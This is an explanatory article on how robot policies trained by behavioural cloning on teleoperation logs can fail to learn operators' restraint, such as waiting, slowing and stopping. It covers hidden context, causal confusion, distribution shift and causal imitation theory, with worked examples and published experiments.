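# What human restraint is lost when teleoperation logs train autonomous policies

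## How a recording of a human operator becomes a policy, and where restraint can drop out

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance. Operators steer drones, surgical instruments, mobile robots and sometimes cars this way. They watch the machine or its video feed and move a joystick, a headset controller or a second robot arm, and the machine follows. A computer can record all of this, and engineers use the recordings to train software that later does the same job without an operator. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports on more than 200,000 hours of recordings, covering some 20,000 tasks, at the robot maker AgiBot.

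Part of an operator's skill is knowing when to hold back. Operators wait for a colleague's hand to pass, ease off when a lid sticks, or leave a job alone because something about the room seems wrong. The recording may capture the pause without the reason for it, and sometimes it captures neither. Whether software trained on the recording will hold back in the same situations depends on what the recording contains and how the training method uses it.

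### What a teleoperation log contains

A teleoperation log is a time-stamped record of what a remotely controlled machine sensed and what its operator commanded. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) describes a small, typical one. The robot is an SO-101, a desktop arm with five joints and a gripper, built from a few hundred dollars' worth of parts. The operator moves a "leader" arm by hand, and a "follower" arm copies it to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. One camera faces the table and another sits on the gripper, each taking 30 images a second. The log also holds the six measured joint positions and the six that the operator commanded. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations averaging 17 seconds, or 514 frames, for a total of a little over an hour.

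Such data usually goes into a standard file. Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, the documentation for a widely used open format, lists the robot's state, the action, the camera images and a time stamp for each moment. It also lists a plain-language description of the task and markers for where each episode (one recorded attempt) begins and ends. Laboratories can add signals such as depth, but the basic list has no field for what the operator heard, what they saw outside the camera's frame, what a supervisor told them, or why they paused.

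Hidden context is anything that influenced the operator's action but is missing from the policy's input. Sound is the clearest example. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* that Open X-Embodiment, which pools robot data from 21 institutions, has no synchronised microphone recordings. If an operator waited for a click or a shout, such data would show the wait but not the sound.

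### Behavioural cloning

A policy is a learned rule that turns sensor readings into actions. The most direct way to get one from a log is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the operator's recorded action from the recorded observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the idea to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as ordinary supervised learning. Engineers collect demonstrations, for instance from a human operator's logs, choose a measure of how far a prediction is from the demonstrated action, and adjust the policy until that measure is small.

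For a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the log, split into single examples. In each example, $h$ is the history of what the machine has sensed up to that moment, $g$ is the task ("put the green ball in the basket"), and $a$ is the command, or short run of commands, that the operator then gave. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$ is the probability the policy assigns to the operator's action given that history and task, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all examples. Because of the logarithm and the minus sign, the loss $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$ is small when the policy assigns high probability to the operator's actions.

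The operator's reasons enter this formula only if they left some trace in $h$ or $g$. The average also gives every example the same weight, so a frame in which the operator stopped short of someone's fingers counts as much as a frame of empty travel, and there are far more frames of empty travel.

Many policies output a movement rather than a table of probabilities. If operators acted differently in what looks like the same situation, the movement such a policy learns depends on its training loss. Training on squared error pulls the policy toward the mean of the recorded actions, while training on absolute error pulls it toward the median. "Generative" policies, which refine random noise into a movement, can instead produce one of the recorded alternatives. *Physical AI* gives the example of a cup that some operators grasp by the handle and others by the rim, where the average of the two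 movements may fail to grasp the cup.

### Distribution shift, offline error and closed-loop tests

A cloned policy trains on situations the operator got into, but when it acts, it meets situations that result from its own actions. This difference is called distribution shift. If the gripper arrives slightly to one side of the ball, the next image is a little unlike anything in the log, the next prediction is a little worse, and the errors build on each other. Distribution shift probably affects restraint because careful operators seldom get into situations where only an abrupt stop will help, so their logs contain few examples of such stops.

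There are two ways to judge a policy. Offline error is how far its predictions are from recorded actions it was not trained on, and it is easy to measure because the policy doesn't have to act. In a closed-loop test, the policy acts in simulation or on a machine, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

Error on held-out demonstrations and success on the robot can disagree badly. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared offline error on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 runs on the same desktop arm. The type of policy with the lowest offline error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. Part of that mismatch comes from the scoring, because Cowling measured this policy's error over a shorter stretch of movement than the others'. SmolVLA and π0.5, two pretrained models, allow a fairer comparison because they were scored over equal stretches.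 After training on 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly identical, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its runs and π0.5 in 73%. Almost the whole gap came from runs in which the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal that failure, because the operator always moved. When SmolVLA's arm did start, offline error predicted its success rate rather well.

All of this evidence comes from one task on one arm, in dimmer light than in the demonstrations. But the same reasoning applies to the opposite failure, a policy that goes ahead when it shouldn't. If every held-out recording shows a task that someone started and finished, evaluating a policy on those recordings can't penalise it for starting.

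### What counts as restraint

Restraint here means an operator's choice to wait, slow down, use less force, not begin, stop or hand over when the task could have continued. This excludes forced stoppages, such as when a motor overheats or the operator sits still because the video has frozen.

People often show restraint in everyday life. A driver with a green light waits for a pedestrian who is still crossing. Someone carrying a full pan of hot oil slows down when a child comes into the kitchen. A person tugging at a jammed drawer feels the wood begin to give and pulls more gently. A gardener puts off mowing because the neighbours' children are lying on the grass. Someone drilling into a wall hears the pitch change and stops. An amateur halfway through rewiring a lamp stops and calls an electrician.

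These choices show up differently in a log. Waiting and stopping appear as rows in which the joints hardly move, and slowing appears as smaller changes in position from one row to the next. Gentler force barely shows in a log of joint positions, except perhaps as a smaller gap between the commanded position and the one the arm reached. A handover looks like the end of an episode, or like an unexplained change in style if a second person continues under the same label. If the operator decides not to start, the log contains no rows for that decision.

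### A worked example: 1,000 approaches

Suppose a remotely operated cart approaches a loading bay 1,000 times. For simplicity, each approach involves one decision, to stop or go on. The log records the cart's camera images, its speed and the operator's commands, but no sound. The operator stops on 50 of the approaches, each time because they hear a person behind a partition whom the cameras don't see. Up to the moment of decision, the images look alike whether or not anyone is there.

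What will behavioural cloning make of this? If the policy gives stopping a probability $p$, its average loss is

$$-\left[0.05\log p + 0.95\log(1-p)\right]$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.05$. The best possible clone therefore holds that there is a 5% chance of a stop at every approach, occupied or not. Its loss never falls below about 0.2 (in natural logarithms), and a million further approaches of the same kind would not lower it, because the thing that separates the 50 from the 950 is not in the file.

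Suppose the clone makes 1,000 new approaches, again with a person behind the partition in 50 of them. If it always picks the most likely action, it never stops, because going on is always more likely. If it samples its actions, it stops at random in 5% of approaches. On average, it stops in 2.5 of the 50 approaches where someone is there and drives on towards the person in the other 47.5. It also stops needlessly in 47.5 of the 950 approaches where nobody is there. If it averages speeds, and the operator's speeds were 20 centimetres a second or zero, it travels at 19 centimetres a second everywhere, which is too slight a slowdown to protect anyone.

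The usual checks would not catch this. The clone that never stops agrees with the operator in 950 of 1,000 approaches, and the sampling clone in only 905, so the clone with no restraint scores higher on offline accuracy. Counting stops would not expose the sampling clone either, because it makes 50 on average, the same as the operator.

The example is deliberately harsh in assuming that no visible cue accompanies the person's presence, because often one does. Swamy (2022) observes in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign might still infer it from other cars slowing down. There are, however, mathematical limits to what a policy can recover this way.

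The Maniformer team ran an experiment with the same structure, but the choice was which arm to use rather than whether to stop. The robot had to pick up a block outside its initial view with the nearer hand. When the operators stood in the room and could see the block, the resulting policy chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials. Limiting the operators to the robot's view did not help if they already knew where the block was (53%). When they first leaned the robot over to look, so that the block appeared on camera before the choice, the policy chose the correct arm every time. It still completed only 60% of the pick-and-place tasks, but the failures were not due to the missing cue.

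### Four ways restraint can be lost

An operator's restraint can fail to carry over to the policy in at least four ways. The machine may not have sensed the cue that made the operator hold back. The policy may have learned to associate the stop with the wrong cue. Someone may have deleted the stop from the data. The operator may also have declined the task, in which case there would be no log of it.

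The loading bay is an example of an unsensed cue, and adding a sensor may not be enough to fix it. Nie and colleagues note that many policies carry out a short run of commands before taking in anything new, so they can miss a beep that starts and ends in the meantime. Their own system therefore keeps a running memory of recent sound, and their benchmark counts a run as failed if it finishes before the sound it was supposed to wait for. The system succeeded in 81% of the benchmark's tasks, and in 70% of trials across four tasks on a physical arm.

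A policy can also learn to stop on the wrong cue, even when the right one is in the log. Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on something that accompanies the operator's action but does not cause it, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Similarly, if a human partner always points at an object after the same few seconds, a policy can do well on the recordings by waiting that long and ignoring the gesture. To guard against this in *HABIT*, a set of 10,563 robot demonstrations with a person present, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had the partner vary the delay before pointing.

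Operators and engineers usually have good reasons for deleting data. In the recording program described in Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet*, pressing the left arrow key deletes the current episode and restarts it. The key is meant for fumbled attempts, but an operator can also press it after stopping because a cable has caught on the gripper. The finished dataset then contains only the attempt in which nothing caught. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) finds that most robot datasets are strongly biased towards success, and that failed and nearly failed runs are often discarded. Some engineers also use pause filtering, which removes stretches with little or no movement from demonstrations before training, regardless of why the robot stood still. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) mentions a scoring tool that checks episodes for idle time.

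A declined task is the hardest kind of restraint to trace, because recording tends to begin when the work does, and an operator who looks at the scene and says no usually leaves no recording. At most, the refusal may appear as an episode without motion, which may itself be discarded. *Visible Touch* (2026), a study of contact sensing, collected 400 demonstrations and rejected three. In all three, the operator had paused the robot for a long set-up and never moved it. Apparently no warning was lost, but a deliberate refusal would have looked much the same in the file and would also have been rejected.

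Restraint can also be missing from the data because nothing called for it during recording. Song and colleagues observe that laboratories usually collect robot data with no people in the workspace, so operators never need to pause for someone's hand.

Their work is also the best evidence here that some of the loss can be repaired. They told operators to pull the robot's arms back whenever they risked hitting the human partner, and banned any signal between the two people that the recording did not capture. They then trained two existing models on these demonstrations and, separately, on matching ones made in an empty workspace, averaging about 200 episodes per condition. Over 20 trials per task, both models gained most from the demonstrations with a partner on tasks where the person and robot worked side by side and the robot had to give way. Policies can therefore learn at least to yield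 from demonstrations, when the recording shows both the operator yielding and the reason for it.

### Haste, bad habits and pauses nobody needs

Operators pass on haste as well as restraint, and not every hesitation is worth preserving. Song and colleagues found that people who knew the script could start moving the arm before their partner had pointed at anything, so the researchers had to forbid it. According to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, beginners move more slowly than experts and also make more errors, so slowness is not a reliable sign of care.

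Equipment causes many pauses. When the video feed is delayed, the operator overshoots, waits to see what happened and corrects. In a simulated test by the Maniformer team, adding 200 milliseconds of delay roughly doubled the time operators needed to reach a two-centimetre target, from about 13 seconds to 26. Policies learn some of this behaviour. When the team replaced 80% of a set of clean demonstrations with ones containing pauses and detours, the trained policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance and about 45% of the extra jerkiness, and the task time rose from 25.3 seconds to 32.6.

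Cutting pauses can even make a policy work. Cowling's demonstrations began with a few seconds in which the operator had not yet moved. Diffusion Policy, one of the generative methods, failed to start in 106 of 110 runs after training on them. Cowling removed the idle opening, a median of 2.8 seconds per demonstration, and retrained the policy. It then failed to start in 15 of 150 runs, and successes rose from 3 in 110 to 49 in 150. The idle opening was not the only cause of the failures, since two other kinds of policy trained on the uncut demonstrations and always started. Still, those seconds seem to have contained nothing of value.

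An idle stretch at the start of a recording and a pause while someone moves their hand off the table can look alike in the joint readings, so a rule that removes motionless stretches will remove both. The Maniformer team advises keeping movements that an operator made to look at something or avoid it, along with the information that prompted them, and dealing with lag and awkward controls at the source.

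## Braking learned from the wrong cue: the causal confusion experiments

De Haan and colleagues introduce causal confusion with a hypothetical example before turning to experiments. A camera inside a car films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One policy trains on the full image, and another trains on the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well on recorded drives. On the road, the policy trained with the dashboard covered brakes for pedestrians. The other brakes only when the light is on, and because the light comes on only when the car brakes, it never starts braking.

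In the loading bay, the sound that made the operator stop was missing from the log. Here the pedestrian is in the picture, but so is the brake indicator light, which predicts the recorded braking just as well and is easier to use. The two cues differ in how the driver would respond if someone tampered with them. In the log, the driver is nearly always braking when the light is on, so $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is close to 1. If a mechanic rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would ignore it. Statisticians write the probability of braking in that case as $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$, and it equals the driver's ordinary rate of braking. The log supplies only the first probability. Once the policy drives, its own commands control the light, so the light no longer correlates with the driver's reasons for braking.

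### Adding the previous action to the input

To produce the effect deliberately, de Haan and colleagues gave policies the previous action as an extra input. The five tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, a digit in the corner of the screen encoded the previous action. Comparison policies had the same network and demonstrations but did not receive the previous action. The demonstrators were programs trained by trial and error, so the experiments involved no human restraint.

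All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy that had the previous action made smaller errors on held-out demonstrations than the one without it, but scored fewer points when it played, so choosing between them by this error alone would have selected the worse player.

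The researchers used MountainCar to test whether a statistical search of the log could expose the false cue. The two real causes of the demonstrator's action shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with it, and the false cue shared 0.65, more than one of the real causes. The researchers then measured how much information each input added once the preceding state and action were known. All three figures fell below 0.03 bits, because the car's present state follows almost entirely from the preceding one. This second test would therefore have ruled out the real causes along with the false cue.

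### The same symptom in a driving simulator

These tasks are artificial because the researchers planted the false cue themselves. For a more natural case, they turned to *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, in which Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The demonstrator was the game's own navigation system, recorded over 2.5 million frames. The policies received the view through the windscreen and an overhead map of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the map also showed where the car itself had just been.

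Wang and colleagues drew the map with either the direction of travel or north at the top. De Haan's group reproduced only the direction-of-travel results, but the results for both orientations show the same pattern.

| Map orientation | Car's past positions | Offline "perplexity" | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | shown | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
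| Direction of travel | not shown | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| North | shown | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |
| North | not shown | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |

Wang and colleagues define perplexity as the average negative log-probability that behavioural cloning minimises, so lower perplexity means better predictions. In the direction-of-travel version, adding the past positions raised the probability that the policy typically gave to the demonstrator's action from about 37% to 43%, but roughly doubled both collisions and interventions on the road. The distances have no stated unit. If they are in metres, they do not match the intervention rates, because 1.30 interventions per 100 metres would put interventions about 77 metres apart. In that case, the two columns presumably average the runs differently.

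The game's own driver intervened when the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds. The policies with history therefore seem to have both hit things and gotten stuck more often. However, the spreads are wide, and the experiment does not identify which feature of the trail misled the policy. Wang and colleagues attributed the result to overfitting, and the causal interpretation came later.

### Why stops are especially exposed

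Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment earlier. Suppose a log covers a ten-minute drive at ten rows a second, and the driver stops ten times. The log has 6,000 rows, and the driver switches between braking and not braking in only 20 of them. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right in 99.7% of the rows, but it never brakes if it starts out driving, and it keeps braking if something else applies the brake.

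The 20 rows where it fails are the ones that contain the driver's judgement. During the rest of a stop, the car's stillness predicts the next action so well that looking at the pedestrian or the traffic light barely improves the policy's predictions. Other tasks have the same structure wherever an operator holds still for a while, though stillness is a less reliable predictor for a robot arm that pauses for half a second than for a car that waits a minute at a red light.

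*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes how a driving policy that receives a record of its recent motion can fail to stop at stop signs. The policy may learn to stop only if that record already shows it slowing down. When it drives by itself, nothing starts the slowing, so it never stops. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale removed the past motion from a random half of the training examples, so that the policy had to base its predictions on other information.

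In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) report tests that showed the opposite failure, in which a car stops and does not restart. They call this the inertia problem. Their policies received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right". In the training data, the throttle was nearly always at zero when the car was stopped, so the policies learned to keep a stopped car still. Removing the speed input was not a solution, because a policy needs the car's speed to determine whether to accelerate or brake.

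Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving by an automated demonstrator. As the number of hours increased, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stayed still, and most of the best overall results came from only 10 hours. The additional hours contained more of the same waiting at lights and few new situations.

Training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive helped somewhat. It pushed the network to pick up visible signs of how fast a car should be going, such as free road or the colour of a light. In a new town with new weather, the share of completed drives rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to start moving again after stopping.

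Chance also affected the result. Two policies trained with the same data and settings, but different random numbers, developed different faults in dense traffic. One braked less reliably and tended to run into the cars ahead. The other crashed less but often ran out of time because it kept stopping when there was no danger. The amount of restraint in a log therefore does not by itself determine how much the trained policy will have.

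### Choosing among candidate causes

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training policies for many possible sets of causes and then finding out by experiment which set is right. The method first splits the observation into separate factors. For MountainCar and Hopper, these are the numbers in the state. For the Atari games, another network compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which ideally describe separate things such as the ball, the paddle and the printed digit.

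Each factor either is or isn't a cause of the demonstrator's action, so $n$ factors give $2^n$ candidate sets, which is over a billion for 30 factors. Training a policy for each would be hopeless. Instead, they train one network that can play the part of any of them, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{G}\left[\ell\big(f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]),\, A\big)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the list of factors and $A$ is the demonstrator's action. $G$ is a list of ones and zeros, drawn at random for each example, that marks which factors the policy may use. Multiplying $X$ by $G$ sets the other factors to zero. The network $f_\phi$ also receives $G$ so that it can distinguish a factor that was blanked from one whose actual value is zero. The function $\ell$ measures the prediction error. After training, an engineer can set $G$ to select any combination of factors and get a policy that relies only on those.

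Engineers can choose $G$ in two ways. If an expert is available, they run the mixture of policies, find the situations where the candidates disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. They then favour the sets of factors that best predict the expert's answers. If no expert is available, they run the candidates in the task and record each run's total reward. In both cases, a simple regression estimates how much each factor helps or hurts, so they don't need to try every combination.

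After tens of trial runs on MountainCar and Hopper, the method came close to the performance of policies that had never had the false cue. The researchers checked that it had picked the right factors. It also matched policies without the false cue on Pong and UpNDown, and did better than the confused policy on Enduro. Randomly removing inputs, as in *ChauffeurNet*, helped less, and among the Atari games it helped only on UpNDown.

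The natural comparison for the version that asks an expert is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. In DAgger, the policy acts, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right action, and engineers add these labels to the data and retrain. They repeat this so that the policy learns from its own mistakes. To reach comparable rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The causal method needed far fewer because its questions only had to distinguish between a limited set of candidates. However, it closed only part of the gap, and asking an expert did not work at all on the Atari games.

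The method also depends on separating the input cleanly into factors. When the researchers scrambled the MountainCar inputs so that each number mixed real and false cues, the score after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165 (closer to zero is better). A camera image of a workshop is much harder to separate than a game screen, and the researchers tested the method only on synthetic tasks. Trial runs reveal a missing stop only if the reward penalises it and the policy can fail to stop without hurting anyone, which in practice requires a simulator.

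### The objection that nothing was hidden

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that such policies fail but reject the causal diagnosis. In the experiments that added the previous action to the policy's input, the input still contained every relevant variable. If the log also contains enough examples of every combination, including a lit brake light with no reason to brake, ordinary prediction gives the same answer as an experiment would. With unlimited data of this kind and a flexible enough network, behavioural cloning recovers the demonstrator's rule. They argue that a policy relies on the previous action because its data or its network is limited, and that this reliance leads to failure under distribution shift.

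Their example is a car at a yellow light. In the log, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next. The policy receives its previous action as an input, so after braking once by mistake it brakes again, until it reaches a situation the human driver never demonstrated.

The objection has some experimental support. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavioural cloning from 25 demonstrations nearly matched the demonstrator on standard control tasks, scoring −107.8 against −99.6 on MountainCar and 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan's group, and report reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. This weakens the case that these benchmarks reveal a deep causal problem. It is weaker evidence against the driving results, and Spencer and colleagues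 say the benchmarks are so easy that they don't reproduce what happens on real machines.

Their account includes a theory of when each repair works. Let $T$ be the number of decisions in a run and $\epsilon$ the policy's error rate. If one mistake can throw the policy off course for the rest of the run, the expected number of mistakes can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$. If the policy knows how to recover, it grows only as $T\epsilon$. For 100 decisions and an error rate of one in 1,000, these limits are 10 and 0.1 mistakes, respectively.

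When the network can represent the demonstrator's rule exactly, the recommended remedy is more data and a bigger network. When it cannot, the remedy depends on whether the demonstrator ever visited the situations the policy gets into. Suppose the policy spends 10% of its time dangerously close to people and the operator spent 1% there. Engineers with a simulator can estimate that ratio and give those recorded moments ten times the weight in training. If the operator was never that close, the logs contain no such moments to reweight, and someone has to supply new labels, as in DAgger. Policies trained on careful operators' logs are the most likely to need those labels.

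An engineer who suspects a wrong cue therefore looks for an input to remove or to test by intervention, while one who suspects distribution shift leaves the inputs alone and changes the data. The survey *Physical AI* mostly favors the distribution-shift explanation and advises engineers to check data coverage, the length of the history, training choices and the shift at deployment before blaming supervised learning itself. Any added data must differ from the existing data, however. The additional hours that Codevilla and colleagues collected reinforced the false cue because they repeated the same correlation.

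*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually happened in front of a white background. When tested against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, causing that book to fall, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. The researchers used a tool that traces failures back to particular demonstrations, rebalanced the training set, and raised success to 84%. Changing the data had largely fixed the policy's reliance on a wrong cue, without a search over causes.

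Spencer and colleagues do agree with de Haan's group about cases like the loading bay, where the cue never reached the policy's input.

### Whether newer robot policies still copy

Most of the early evidence concerns policies that output one action at a time. Many current robot policies generate several dozen actions at once, often using diffusion, and researchers have tested whether these policies still copy past actions when given a long history. The tests measure task completion rather than how well a policy judges when to stop, so they provide only indirect evidence about restraint.

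Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement of whether policies copy their previous actions, in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one alone, first on demonstrations and then on the policy's own runs, and divided the first error by the second. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are easier to predict from its previous actions than the demonstrator's were, as copying would make them. On three simulated tasks, older regression policies scored above 1, while diffusion policies scored far below it, with a dependence on previous actions some 10 to 100 times weaker than the demonstrators'. A jerky policy would also score low, so the ratio doesn't prove that diffusion policies ignore their past, but it is evidence against simple copying.

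History still hurt performance when Torne and colleagues tested policies on four physical tasks. Policies without history succeeded in 15% of trials on average, while policies with plain history scored close to zero on three of the four tasks. Torne and colleagues trained the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones, which is nearly the reverse of the earlier repairs, and average success rose to 70%.

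Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, got a less favourable result from the same repair. On four other physical tasks, average success was 14.4% without history, 12.8% with plain history and 31.8% with the reconstruction of past actions. Success reached 53.6% when a vision-language model picked out a few key moments for the policy to use. One task involves a kind of stopping, because the robot must put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and then press a button. Policies without history often pressed it after one handful. Policies with plain history sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and opened it, replaying the demonstrated sequence whatever the cameras showed, which looks much like the old copying problem.

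Sobol Mark and colleagues blame thin coverage of possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length, while operators demonstrate only a few. In a simulated task that required pressing buttons in order, they trained a policy to track explicitly how many it had pressed. The policy tracked the count more accurately on held-out demonstrations but less accurately on its own runs, and its success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. On a mug-swapping task, with enough extra demonstrations, a policy given plain history performed as well as one given key moments, as the distribution-shift account would predict.

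*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the harm from long histories often comes from design choices. It compares nearly 200 policies, varying the task, the amount of data, the network and the length of the history. One common network design failed badly with long histories, while another worked well on many tasks and improved with more data. The second design achieved a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 steps. When policies with long histories failed, they usually executed the movement poorly rather than losing track of earlier events. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting followed by distribution shift, and note that nobody has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

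In driving, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still describes copying as a significant challenge and introduces a closed-loop simulator and a benchmark to expose it.

Removing history would prevent a policy from copying it, but can also make the policy much less successful. In *ActMem* (2026), success on 26 memory tasks fell from 52.3% to 17.7% without history. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) tested a record of the robot's own executed actions, much like the input that caused the trouble in Pong. Removing the record lowered success by 41.7 percentage points on one task and 6.7 on another, but raised it from 45% to 50% on a third. In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained with up to ten steps of history lost between 3.5 and 22.2 points when they could use only the current step. Cutting the history from ten steps to five changed almost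 nothing, so a short history may be enough for many tasks.

Withholding a suspicious signal, as surgical researchers have done with an instrument's jaws, can also deprive a policy of information it needs. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy without the robot's joint readings followed recorded demonstrations as accurately as the full policy, but often failed to grasp anything when it acted. When the researchers restarted failed runs from just before the grasp, the full policy succeeded in 94.4% of them and the policy without joint readings in 5.6%. As in Pong, the problem was not visible in the offline error, though here it came from removing a necessary input rather than including a harmful one.

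*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) used a more selective check, editing only the earlier video while holding the current image, the robot's state and the instruction fixed. Removing a relevant event changed the policy's output, but removing an uneventful stretch of the same length did not. Engineers could test braking the same way by showing the policy a person in its path, once with a history of steady motion and once with a history of slowing down. If it brakes only in the second case, it has learned to continue braking but not to start.

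## When the operator knows more than the log: theory and tests with human operators

A person demonstrating driving can hear a horn, but a car with only cameras does not record it. The log then shows the driver reacting to something the learner will never sense. At the loading bay, no other sensor made up for the missing sound. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) examines when other sensors can make up for what is missing.

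In their example, three quantities describe the traffic in front of the car ($F$), behind it ($B$) and beside it ($S$). Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn sounds when an odd number of them equal 1. The driver reacts exactly when it sounds, which is always the right choice. A learner with cameras facing all three ways can work out whether the horn is sounding and react as the driver did. Without the side camera, it can't tell whether the count is odd or even, because $S$ is as likely to be 0 as 1, so any rule it follows is right half the time.

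Real drivers do not honk according to such a formula. A driver may honk at a child whom only they can see, and a learner's car with a full set of cameras but no microphone would then miss the warning.

### A perfect mimic that earns half as much

A learner can match everything visible in an expert's behaviour and still do badly. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) demonstrates this with drone footage of a highway. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights, which the drivers watch.

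In the simplest version, every quantity is 0 or 1. $Z$ stands for the visible traffic, $L$ for the tail light of the car in front, $X$ for the driver's action and $Y$ for the reward, which is 1 if the action was right. $U$ is an unseen influence on the tail light. $Z$ and $U$ are independent coin flips, and the rest follows from three rules:

$$L = Z \oplus U, \qquad X = Z \oplus \neg L, \qquad Y = X \oplus Z \oplus L$$

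The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal, and $\neg$ swaps 0 and 1. The rules keep the arithmetic easy and are not meant as driving advice. There are four equally likely cases.

| Visible traffic $Z$ | Unseen influence $U$ | Tail light $L$ | Expert's action $X$ | Expert's reward $Y$ | Reward for the opposite action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
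| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, for instance, the tail light is off, so $\neg L$ is 1 and the expert chooses $X = 0 \oplus 1 = 1$. The expert's reward is $1 \oplus 0 \oplus 0 = 1$, as it is in every other row.

The drone's log contains only the columns for $Z$ and $X$. When $Z$ is 0, the expert chooses 1 in one case and 0 in the other, and the same is true when $Z$ is 1. Behavioural cloning therefore learns to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the traffic looks like. The clone picks the right action half the time, and its average reward is 0.5. No other rule based on $Z$ does better, because the right action is always the opposite of $U$, and $Z$ carries no information about $U$.

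Yet the clone produces every combination of traffic and action exactly as often as the expert does. An engineer comparing only the logged columns would find no difference between the two, however much footage the drone had collected.

### When imitation is still possible

Cloning works if the learner sees everything the expert based the action on. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can also work with less, provided that whatever makes the expert act differently in situations that look the same to the learner affects the outcome only through the action. If some set of recorded inputs meets this condition, a clone that uses those inputs will match the expert's results. If no set does, then in at least one scenario consistent with what engineers know about the causes at work, no policy learned from the log can match those results.

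Suppose the log has no sound and an operator sometimes pauses because a phone rings. The ringing has nothing to do with whether it is safe to move, so a clone that pauses at random just as often will do equally well. Footsteps, like any good reason for holding back, affect both the decision to pause and what would happen without the pause. The condition therefore fails for justified restraint unless the recording contains another sign of the reason, as the footage from the three cameras did for the horn.

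Someone who knows the work has to say what influences what, because the log alone does not show whether the condition holds. Statistical tests can sometimes detect that information is missing.

Adding more inputs does not always help, either. In a second highway experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the log also recorded whether the car on the left was braking. That car's driver responded to the same hidden tail light and to the weather, while the expert's speed did not depend on the weather. The weather therefore affected the speed of a clone that used the left car's braking as a clue to the tail light. Summed over the possible rewards, this clone's reward distribution differed from the expert's by 0.2937, compared with 0.0018 for a clone that ignored the left car.

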